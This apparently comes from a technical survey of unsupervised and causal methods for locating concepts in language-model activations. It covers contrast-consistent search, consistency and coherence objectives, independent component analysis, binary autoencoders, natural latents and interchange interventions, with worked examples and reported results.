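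To see whether CCS still worked when a model's output was false, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, a series of correct answers had a similar effect on the outputs, so the absurd answers may have disrupted the model simply because they were unusual text. CCS kept its accuracy when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, but dropped from 81.0 to 73.5 percent when it used those from the decoder, which produces the answer.

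Transfer between tasks is better evidence that CCS found something general. A readout fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than readouts fitted to each dataset separately.

### What the two parts of the loss do

The confidence loss does more than prevent CCS from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS had worked well with Llama-2-7B. Average accuracy on each dataset was between 87 and 100 percent with both parts, between 81 and 100 percent with the confidence loss alone, and between 60 and 70 percent with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss alone still did badly after they ruled out the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of w and removing every direction along which the training activations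 did not vary.

Consistency is easy to achieve along any direction where the activations vary little. Both scores are then close to zero, so both outputs are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1 regardless of the text. The confidence loss steers the search away from these directions and towards prominent features, the ones that account for much of the variation in the activations. CCS therefore relies on truth being prominent as well as on the logic of negation.

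Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the size of the scores. One version of their method looks for the w that minimises

r(w) = 2 Σ (w·h+)(w·h−) / Σ [(w·h+)² + (w·h−)²],

where the sums run over all pairs and h+ and h− have their averages subtracted. The value is −1 when the two scores in every pair are exact opposites, whether they are large or small. Finding the best w is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that needs no random starting point and ranks other directions as well. A second version uses a difference in place of the ratio. Both matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable.

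The ranking can show when the pairs differ in more than one way. On a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, while the second predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time.

Fry's group also found that the exact formula matters little. Their alternative loss favours directions along which the two activations in a pair are far apart and their midpoint stays near zero. It averaged 75.6 percent accuracy, against 71.1 percent for CCS, although they used labels to balance the two criteria. Taking the direction along which the differences h+ − h− vary most gave 73.1 percent, and random directions gave 63.9 percent. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS works because of the contrast pairs.

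They also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one question-answering dataset, the readout from UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than the readout from its decoder, but it was right 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for the decoder readout.

### From one relation to many

Negation is only one of the relations that truth satisfies. In a 2023 essay, Kaarel Hänni treats CCS as one case of a general procedure for finding concepts. The procedure starts with a set of related concepts and a list of relations that their values must satisfy. Most of these relations are equations between a concept's values on a few connected inputs, such as a statement and its negation.

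The next step is to rearrange each equation so that one side is zero. The other side, r, then measures how far a candidate readout is from satisfying the relation. For negation, r = 1 − p(x+) − p(x−). Squaring and adding gives

L = Σₖ λₖ Σₜ rₖ(t)²,

where k runs over the relations, t runs over the groups of inputs to which a relation applies, and λₖ is the weight the researcher gives to relation k. Further terms can cover requirements that aren't equations, such as the requirement that a concept's value should vary between inputs.

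Nobody has a list of all the features the network actually uses, so Hänni searches a smooth family of candidates instead, such as all functions of the form sigmoid(w·h + b). A small change to w or b makes a small change to the loss, which lets gradient descent search the family. But most of its members match nothing the network uses, which is why Hänni calls them "prefeatures". A penalty on the weights can favour simpler prefeatures.

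Before running the search, the researcher should ask whether anything else at least as natural for the network would also get a low loss. If so, they should add a relation that the intended concept satisfies and the alternative violates.

A labelled example is also a relation, but it involves only one input, as in "the concept's value on this review is 1". Supervised and unsupervised readouts therefore lie on a scale of how many relations the researcher has to supply. Hänni argues that a concept must be very natural for the network if a handful of relations is enough to identify it, but not necessarily if identifying it takes thousands of labels.

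### The link to Ramsification

Hänni compares the procedure to Ramsification, a technique from the philosophy of science that gives meaning to a theory's new terms without defining them one by one. Suppose a theory consists of three claims: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who knows what tickling and lightning are, but not what "electron" and "charge" mean, can replace the unknown words with variables. The theory then becomes the claim that there are properties X and Y such that things with X have Y, things with Y tickle, and things with X cause lightning. "Electron" and "charge" refer to whatever properties X and Y make this claim true.

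Hänni uses a version, learned from a talk by team member June Ku, that allows for error. It picks the meanings that make the theory's claims false in as few cases as possible, much as training picks the weights with the lowest loss. CCS corresponds to a very short theory of truth, in which a statement and its negation have values that add up to 1, and one of them is close to 0.

Hänni raises two difficulties with Ramsification. It is unclear which meanings are candidates, and some contrived meaning will probably always fit the theory very well. Searching inside a trained network might help with both, because the network has a definite set of candidates, many of which are there because they were useful for predicting text. This is a hope about networks that the logic of Ramsification does not guarantee.

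The essay also connects CCS to an old dispute about truth. On the coherence theory, beliefs are true if they fit together, while on the correspondence theory they are true if they match the world. A search that uses only negation looks for coherence. Adding a few labelled facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, brings in some correspondence.

### Truth under modus ponens, and utility over lotteries

One of Hänni's proposals is to make the theory of truth longer by adding rules of inference. Modus ponens is the rule that if P is true and "P implies Q" is true, then Q is true. Put differently, P, "P implies Q" and "not Q" can't all be true together. With v for the readout's output, Hänni writes this as

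min(v(P), v(P implies Q), 1 − v(Q)) = 0,

and the square of the left-hand side becomes a term in the loss. Suppose a readout gives 0.9 to "the review is positive", 0.8 to "if the review is positive, the critic liked the film" and 0.3 to "the critic liked the film". The smallest of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.7, so the term is 0.49. Raising the last output from 0.3 to 0.95 reduces the term to 0.0025.

Modus ponens by itself doesn't determine which output means "true". In standard logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so P and "P implies Q" are never both false. A readout that reversed every answer would therefore never accept both, and the modus ponens term would always be zero. Hänni's full set of conditions also requires the readout to label the axioms of the logic true, which rules out the reversed readout.

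Even the full set of logical tests would not separate a readout of truth from a readout of what Alice believes, if Alice never contradicts herself. The tests are also difficult to word, because "Suppose P, then Q", "P and Q" and "P implies Q" are hard to tell apart in ordinary English, and a network may not interpret them as a logician would. Hänni suggests starting with carefully chosen sentences, such as claims that the height of a famous building lies between two numbers.

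Another example concerns what a network wants, if it wants anything. Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is, and a lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the utility of a lottery that leads to lottery M with probability q and to lottery N otherwise satisfies

U(qM + (1 − q)N) = qU(M) + (1 − q)U(N).

A researcher could describe many lotteries to a language model and search for a readout that satisfies this equation. The readout would have no sigmoid, because utilities need not lie between 0 and 1. No labels are available, since nobody knows the model's utilities in advance.

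Hänni warns that the expectation of any random variable passes the same test. Suppose M gives £100 on a rainy day and N gives nothing on a dry day. An even chance of M or N has an expected payment of £50, halfway between £100 and £0. Its probability of rain is 0.5, halfway between 1 and 0. Both quantities satisfy the equation, even if neither is the model's utility. Looking for preferences between pairs of lotteries has the same problem, because a ranking by expected rainfall is as consistent as a ranking by utility. Hänni suggests prompting or retraining the model to make utility more prominent in its activations. As with CCS, the method would then rely on prominence to distinguish utility from other quantities that satisfy the same relation.

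### What the approach bets on

The approach is most attractive where people can't reliably judge what is true. Training a model to imitate people can teach it their mistakes, and training it to please human raters can teach it mistakes that the raters don't notice. Burns and colleagues hoped to avoid both problems by leaving human judgements of truth out of the objective. Using labels also assumes that the network divides up the world as the labeller does. Hänni notes that if a readout of truth worked without that assumption, people could use it to check whether a model was deceiving them, or to get honest answers to research questions from a model they didn't trust.

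This approach assumes that the intended concept is the most natural thing in the network that satisfies the relations. With too many relations, the search may target something the network doesn't contain, such as a perfectly logical notion of truth in a model that reasons loosely. With too few, something else may satisfy them equally well. CCS runs this second risk, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that a readout of any binary property of the questions, such as Alice's opinion of the review, can reach the lowest possible loss. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on what networks represent most prominently, which only experiments can show.

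### Consistency objectives in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original loss. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS to measure how robust a model's latent knowledge is. But the strongest recent results come from a method that relies less on logic.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels and not for a direction in activation space. It gives a labelled dataset the score

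U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

Here P is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to label yᵢ for input xᵢ given the other labeled examples, I counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the others.

Wen and colleagues use four claims to show what logical consistency and mutual predictability each contribute: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires opposite labels within each opposing pair, which leaves four possible labellings. The model's concept of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, which leaves two. It also makes the labelling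 that treats honesty and correct code as more harmless more likely than its opposite, so mutual predictability also determines the sign.

The algorithm starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Wen's group then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels, using versions of Llama 3.1 that had been trained only to predict text.

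| Accuracy (%) | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM reached about 80 percent accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with 60 percent for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it scored as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. The comparison with CCS isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning changes the whole model while a readout leaves it unchanged. ICM also doesn't show where in the network a concept is.

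Logical consistency was the less important half of the score. Without it, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately, though on the helpfulness task the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen's group credit mutual predictability, the other half, with most of the success, which means that the search selects labels mainly by associations the model has already learned. When they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance.

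*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a prior, which in practice is a pretrained model. In the paper's example, 35 percent of people choose mustard for burgers and 35 percent choose ketchup for fries, but only 17.5 percent choose both. Mayonnaise is less popular for each dish, but 30 percent of people choose it for both, so it is the more coherent pair of answers. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others, not only from earlier ones.

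More coherent answers also have a shorter description, so maximising coherence favours simple patterns over lists of exceptions. Qiu and colleagues proved a lower bound on accuracy for a learner that combines coherence with N labelled examples. The bound improves as the true answers become more probable under the prior, and they conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available. On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining text. That helps explain the results on ordinary questions, but it is less reassuring for questions that people get wrong, because a shared human error may be more coherent than the truth under a model trained on human text. The bound is also uninformative when N is zero, and they offer a conjecture for the case without labels.

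*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods, but not ICM, on harder data. Prominent features other than truth misled most of the methods. Imbalanced training data also caused problems. When 99 or 100 percent of the examples in a training set of computer commands were safe, no method trained on that set had an AUROC above 0.75 at telling safe commands from malicious ones. A readout trained only on labelled comparisons between numbers reached 0.87 on this task with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B version.

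Subtracting the averages should be especially harmful when every training example has the same label, because it then removes information about truth along with information about the final word. CCS did get worse when all the maths solutions in its training set were correct. But when all of them were wrong, it did at least as well as on balanced data, and nobody has explained why. The methods were also nearly as confident about political value judgements as about maths, even though only the maths had definite answers.

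Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would turn to these methods when they had no labels to check the results against. They did not test any richer consistency relations of the kind Hänni proposed.

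## The case for finding concepts by statistical independence

Labelled examples and logical relations both require the researcher to already know something about the intended concept. A third approach instead assumes that natural concepts vary independently of one another. When a coin flip decides Alice's verdict, A and B are independent, but the two entries of the example activation are not, because the first must be 1 or 3 when the second is 2, and 0 or 2 when the second is 0. On this view, A and B describe the input better than the two entries do.

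The joint distribution of independent features is also short to describe. For 20 independent bits, the probability of any combination can be calculated from 20 numbers, one per bit, compared with more than a million numbers if the bits can depend on one another in arbitrary ways.

Independence is a relation between readouts, so the researcher has to fit a whole set of them together. Someone then names each readout by looking at the texts on which it gives a high score.

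### Linear independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical method for finding independent features. It treats each activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of a hidden feature, called a source. It assumes that the sources vary independently of one another across inputs, and the researcher knows neither the sources nor the directions.

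The first step is to centre the activations by subtracting their average. The second is to whiten them by applying a linear map that gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and removes all correlation between coordinates. In the coin-flip data, the four activations (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 2) form a parallelogram, and the two steps turn it into a square centred on the origin.

Whitening doesn't determine the angle of the square, because rotating the square changes neither the variances nor the correlations. The third step is to find the right rotation. If the sides of the square are parallel to the axes, each coordinate takes only the values −1 and 1, and one coordinate gives A while the other gives B. If the square is turned by 45 degrees, each coordinate is a blend of A and B that equals 0 half the time and −1.41 or 1.41 otherwise. The distribution of a blend is closer to a Gaussian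 (a bell curve) than that of A or B alone, so ICA uses the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

The usual algorithm is FastICA. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, write its objective as

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ G(sᵢⱼ), where S = ZWᵀ and WWᵀ = I.

Each row of Z is one of the n whitened activations, W is the rotation, and sᵢⱼ is the score of activation i on component j. The function G(u) = log cosh(u) grows roughly quadratically near zero and roughly linearly for large |u|, so extreme values don't dominate the sum. Another common measure is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised coordinate, minus 3.

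| Coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 | Average of G | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.375 | 0 |
| Fair bit | 0.434 | −2 |
| Equal blend of two fair bits | 0.389 | −1 |
| Bit that is 1 on 1 percent of inputs | 0.098 | 95 |

A rare feature is far from Gaussian, but its average of G is lower than the Gaussian value, so it corresponds to a minimum of this average. FastICA's update rule can find both minima and maxima.

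### Why the sources are identifiable

Pierre Comon proved the main guarantee for linear ICA in 1994. If the sources are independent, the mixing is linear and loses no information, and at most one source is Gaussian, then the distribution of the activations determines the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) restates this result in modern terms.

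The proof starts with two sets of sources that produce the same activations through linear mixing, so a linear map connects them. If the sources within each set are uncorrelated and have variance 1, that map must be a rotation or reflection. Any such map that does more than reorder the sources or flip their signs blends some of them, and blends of independent non-Gaussian sources depend on one another. In the 45-degree example, one coordinate must be 0 when the other is 1.41.

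Independence can't separate Gaussian sources from each other. Two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the data don't determine which rotation is right. A single Gaussian source isn't a problem, because there is no other Gaussian to confuse it with.

The guarantee depends on linear mixing as well as independence. Squires and Ravikumar note that independence alone gives no meaningful guarantee if the mixing can be any invertible function. They also derive a comparable result for sparse features, which can outnumber the dimensions of the activation. If at most s features are active at once and any 2s feature directions are linearly independent, the features are identifiable up to order and scale. Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't enforce the condition on directions, and repeated training runs can give different features.

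The guarantee for ICA also fails if the concepts are correlated in the data. Suppose Alice reads the reviews and judges nine in ten correctly, so that A and B have a correlation of 0.8. ICA always returns uncorrelated coordinates, so it can't return both A and B. The most non-Gaussian coordinates are proportional to the sum and the difference of the two centred bits, with excess kurtoses of −1.9 and 7. The difference is zero when Alice is right, and otherwise its sign shows which way she is wrong. A researcher who wanted sentiment would find only a three-valued mixture of sentiment and Alice's opinion.

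### ICA on language-model activations

Liu and Han tested whether researchers could use ICA to get a first look at a network with little computation before they train an SAE. Building Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of storage for activations. FastICA, by contrast, needs no gradient-based training for each layer.

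They collected one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at random token positions in a general text collection. They also applied ICA to the token vectors that enter each model's first layer.

Standard FastICA often failed on these data, so Liu and Han added three steps. First, they divided every activation by its length, which stopped a few tokens with huge activations from dominating. Second, they loosened the stopping rule, which normally requires every component to have stopped moving. They also accepted a result when 95 percent had stopped, and marked the rest as unstable. Third, if a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and ran FastICA again. The first two steps together raised the number of usable GPT-2 layers from 2 to 10.

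| GPT-2 Small, one million activations per layer | Layers accepted, of 12 | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, strict rule | 2 | 3,492 |
| Raw activations, 95 percent rule allowed | 6 | 2,954 |
| Normalised activations, strict rule | 8 | 3,107 |
| Normalised activations, 95 percent rule allowed | 10 | 2,741 |

The components had much higher kurtosis than random directions, as expected from the objective. Public SAE feature directions had kurtosis in between, although the SAEs were not trained for non-Gaussianity. Liu and Han think this is because interpretable features are selective. A feature that is near zero on most tokens and large on a few has heavy tails, like the 1 percent bit in the table above.

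To see whether people could interpret the components, an expert annotator examined 50 randomly chosen converged components from each model, reading high-scoring examples of each, proposing a label, and writing prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component. One GPT-2 component, labelled "after", scored −22.4 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign is arbitrary, so a large negative score counts as strong activation.

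| Confidence in the label | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts, and judged 121 of them supported and 6 partly supported. Over a third of the 150 components responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to broader patterns, such as gaming language, accusations of bad behaviour, and references back to one of two alternatives. The success rate is high, but the second expert saw the first expert's labels, and neither expert rated SAE features or random directions in the same way. The audit therefore shows that people can label most ICA components, but not that these components are easier to label than SAE features or random directions.

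Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needed. For a high-scoring token, they looked for the shortest preceding text that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Searching for non-Gaussian directions may therefore favour features of single words and short phrases over broader concepts such as a review's sentiment.

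The comparison with SAEs used two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. One test, sparse probing, picks the k features whose averages differ most between two classes, such as world news and other news, and fits a labelled readout on those features alone. ICA was competitive with public SAEs across eight datasets, and it consistently beat the principal components of the activations. On one Gemma layer it also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so having fewer features to choose from does not fully explain its advantage there.

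The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the features most associated with one class to zero and measures the effect on readouts for all classes. Ideally, the score for that class falls and the others stay the same. ICA did better than public SAEs when a small or moderate number of features were removed, but SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it when the number was large. ICA has at most as many components as the activation has entries, so removing many of them disrupts a larger share of the representation than removing the same number of SAE features. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

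These experiments support the idea that non-Gaussian directions are interpretable and useful. They give less direct support to the idea that concepts are independent, because they don't measure how dependent the components remain after the rotation. Each component is also a graded score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and its two sides may need different labels.

### Training through a hard threshold

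An alternative is to make the features themselves binary. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) were concerned that SAE features often make sense only when they are strongly active. One feature they studied fired strongly on Python documentation but weakly on all sorts of text. An SAE can store extra information in a feature's exact strength, which a short label doesn't describe.

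The binary version sets the k largest feature scores for each token to 1 and the rest to 0, and a linear map reconstructs the target vector from these binary features. A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes training difficult. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes outputs with the step function but uses the slope of a sigmoid to compute gradients. An ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at a score of 0 and only 0.018 at a score of 4, so most of the learning comes from scores near the threshold.

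Most of the experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. To score a feature of the small language model SmolLM2-135M, Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation from examples and then used it to predict where the feature was active. Binary transcoders had an unweighted average score over features at least as high as that of ordinary ones, at every layer and for every k.

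When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired, the advantage disappeared, and the binary features were often slightly less interpretable. Some of the binary transcoder's features fired extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these rarely had a clear meaning. None of the ordinary transcoder's features fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. A plain average gives every feature the same weight, regardless of how often it fires.

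Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once hidden in low strengths moved into these very frequent features. Binary features also reconstructed the network's computation less accurately, but they did better on sparse probing at three of the four layers tested. Whether binary features are worse therefore depends on their purpose. The method optimizes for sparsity and good reconstruction, not independence.

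### An entropy penalty on binary features

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that comes closer to rewarding independence. Its network computes each bit by applying a step function to a linear readout of the activation, and it produces four times as many bits as the activation has entries. A second matrix rebuilds the activation from the bits. Training again uses the sigmoid's slope in place of the step function's.

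The penalty depends on a batch of 512 activations, whereas a standard SAE's sparsity penalty looks at one activation at a time. For each bit, let x be the share of the batch in which it equals 1. The penalty is

αₑ Σᵢ (−xᵢ log₂ xᵢ) + α꜀ Σᵢ≠ⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of bits i and j. The first sum stands for the bits' separate entropies. (The full entropy of a bit also includes −(1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which the published formula omits.) Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a constant has an entropy of 0. The first sum discourages features that fire on about half of the inputs, and the second discourages features that fire together.

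As a check, Cho and colleagues generated vectors by adding up random subsets of r perpendicular directions, including each with a fair coin flip, so the true entropy is r bits. With the penalty, the autoencoder's estimate was close to r regardless of how many bits it had available. Without the penalty, the estimate was clearly too high. The test shows that the autoencoder can find how much information there is, but not that each learned bit matches one of the original coin flips. On language models, they report that the method avoided overly frequent features and produced more interpretable features than the SAEs they compared it with.

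### Total correlation as a loss

For a small set of sigmoid readouts, a loss can measure dependence directly. Treat each output pᵢ as the probability that a bit zᵢ equals 1, and compute the probability of every combination of bits by averaging over the inputs:

q(z₁, …, zₖ) = average of Πᵢ pᵢ^zᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − zᵢ).

The loss is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy,

TC = Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z₁, …, zₖ).

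This quantity is the total correlation. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the bits are independent. Gradient descent can minimise it because it changes smoothly with the weights.

For the Alice who judges nine in ten reviews correctly, confident readouts give these values:

| Pair of readouts | Sum of entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
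| A and A XOR B | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0 |
| B and A XOR B | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0 |

The loss rules out the pair that most people would choose. Alice is equally likely to be wrong about positive and negative reviews, so "the review is positive" and "Alice is wrong" are independent, while the review's sentiment and her opinion of it are not. (For the coin-flip Alice, all three pairs have a total correlation of zero.)

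Total correlation can't be the whole objective, because readouts that always output "no" or always output 0.5 are also independent. Training therefore needs a second term, such as one that rewards reconstructing the activation from the bits. If good reconstruction forces the bits to keep all the information in the data, their joint entropy can't change, so lowering the sum of their individual entropies is the same as lowering the total correlation. This is why we would expect the binary autoencoder's entropy penalty to encourage independence.

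The joint entropy is hard to estimate for many readouts, since 20 binary readouts have over a million possible combinations of values. Penalising covariance takes much less computation, but it only removes dependence between pairs. In the coin-flip Alice example, every pair among A, B and A XOR B has zero covariance, but the total correlation of the three is 1 bit because any two determine the third.

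### Natural latents

Full independence seems too strict a requirement when two concepts have a common cause. For example, if Alice has seen the film but not the review, the film's quality can affect both her opinion and the review. One could instead look for the concept that explains the correlation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, develop this idea for latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers rather than observes directly.

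Take two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In terms of entropy, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates the idea with a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. Height and colour are correlated across the field but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Species is also redundant, because either height or colour is enough to identify it.

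Film quality mediates between A and B but isn't redundant, since a good film gets a bad review one time in five. Two batches of 25 reviews come much closer to meeting both conditions. If reviewers judge independently and each is right with probability 0.8, the majority in a batch is wrong about 4 times in 10,000. Wentworth and Lorell allow for such cases by requiring the entropies to be small instead of zero.

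Their main theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. When both latents satisfy mediation, the first agent can be certain that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whichever latent the second agent uses, if and only if its own latent is natural.

The "if" part holds because a redundant latent is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and any variable that makes them independent must contain all the information they share. The "only if" part holds because the second agent could use X₁ as its latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. The first agent's latent must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must be a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information.

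For interpretability, one agent would be a person and the other a network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a network that predicts the rolls of a biased die. If the first hundred rolls are independent of the next hundred given some of the network's activations, those activations must encode the bias, however messy the rest of the network is. If the researcher can also estimate those activations from either hundred rolls alone, they encode almost nothing else. According to the essay, the two conditions are a fairly low-level tool, and everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need several latents with different conditions.

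The guarantee has limits even in theory. An exact natural latent exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and their shared value accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. The two agents' predictions must also agree closely. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* acknowledges that disagreements that are arguably small can sometimes make the theorem fail badly, although the agents could settle them by experiment.

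A more basic objection is that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen X₁ and X₂, and different choices give different natural latents. A collection of dogs may have the natural latent "dog", but the grey three-legged dogs in it share more than that, so they have their own latent. A collection of N dogs has 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty subsets, far too many for any network to represent a latent for each, and the theorem doesn't determine which latents a network will learn.

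One reply, in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, is that latents spread over more of the world are more likely to matter. The common features of cats are relevant wherever there are cats, while the genome of one cat is relevant only near that cat. A critic answered that the features cats share may not be what is important about them, except to an animal such as a mouse. The first reply is a reasonable starting guess about which latents a network will learn, but it adds usefulness as a criterion, which is not part of the two conditions.

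Redundancy also excludes some concepts that people use. A commenter on *Natural Latents The Concepts* points out that you can't tell from any single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, even though you can tell from all the atoms together. Similarly, you need both the review and Alice's verdict to tell whether "Alice is wrong" is true. A researcher looking for sentiment would welcome this exclusion, but it depends on putting the review in X₁ and the verdict in X₂. If X₁ and X₂ are two articles that each quote both the review and the verdict, you can tell from either article whether Alice is wrong.

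Another commenter argues that even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" is natural too, and a researcher still has to separate the two inside the network. The commenter suspects that training on imperfect human judgements works only where the network represents "good" at a much greater scale. That method would then rely on the concept being prominent, as CCS does.

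## The case for finding concepts by their causal role

Tests based on labelled examples, logical relations and statistical independence use only the values a readout outputs. A readout could pass all of these tests while reading a direction that later layers don't use. On the causal view, a readout has found a concept only if changing what it reads changes the network's behaviour in the way that changing the concept should. For example, if the concept is whether a film review is positive, editing the part of the activation that the readout measures should make the network treat a negative review as positive.

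*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. A readout's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. An intervention can test whether the network uses the information and can also make the part wrong on purpose.

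### Interchange interventions

The usual test is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's, and runs the later layers on the result.

Suppose a network answers "Is Alice wrong?" from the two-number activations used earlier. Its later layers compute A as 1 when w·h + b is above zero, with w = (2, −1) and b = −2, and B as 1 when the second entry of h is above 1. The network answers "yes" when A and B differ. Let the base be a negative review that Alice calls negative, with activation (0, 0), and the source a positive review that she calls positive, with activation (3, 2). The network answers "no" to both.

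The part of the activation that carries A is its component along w. Copying that component from the source to the base gives

h′ = h_base + [w·(h_source − h_base) / (w·w)] w = (0, 0) + (4/5)(2, −1) = (1.6, −0.8).

The score is now 2, so the later layers compute with A = 1. The second entry is still below 1, so B remains 0 and the answer changes to "yes", which is correct for a positive review that Alice calls negative. Neither original input produced "yes", so the swap did more than copy the source's answer. The same procedure gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of base and source.

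Copying the first entry of the activation would not work as well. If the source is (2, 0) and the base is (1, 2), the result is (2, 2), which lies on the boundary for A. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the researcher copied the wrong part. A successful swap should also be interpreted with some caution, because none of the four original inputs produces the activation (1.6, −0.8).

### Distributed alignment search

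In a large network nobody knows in advance which part to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds it by gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down a hypothesised causal model. Here, the review determines A, Alice's sentence determines B, and A and B together determine the answer.
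2. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to give each variable.
3. A rotation matrix R turns each activation h into y = Rh. One group of entries in y stands for A, another for B, and the rest for everything else.
4. For each base and source, the method replaces the entries for A (or B) in the base's y with those from the source, rotates the result back with R⁻¹, and runs the later layers.
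5. The researcher makes the same swap in the causal model to get the answer that the network should give. The loss is the cross-entropy between that answer and the network's output. Gradient descent adjusts R and leaves the network unchanged.
6. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

In the example, rotating the axes by about 27 degrees lines up one with (2, −1) and the other with (1, 2). Copying along the first axis then transfers A correctly, and copying along the second transfers B.

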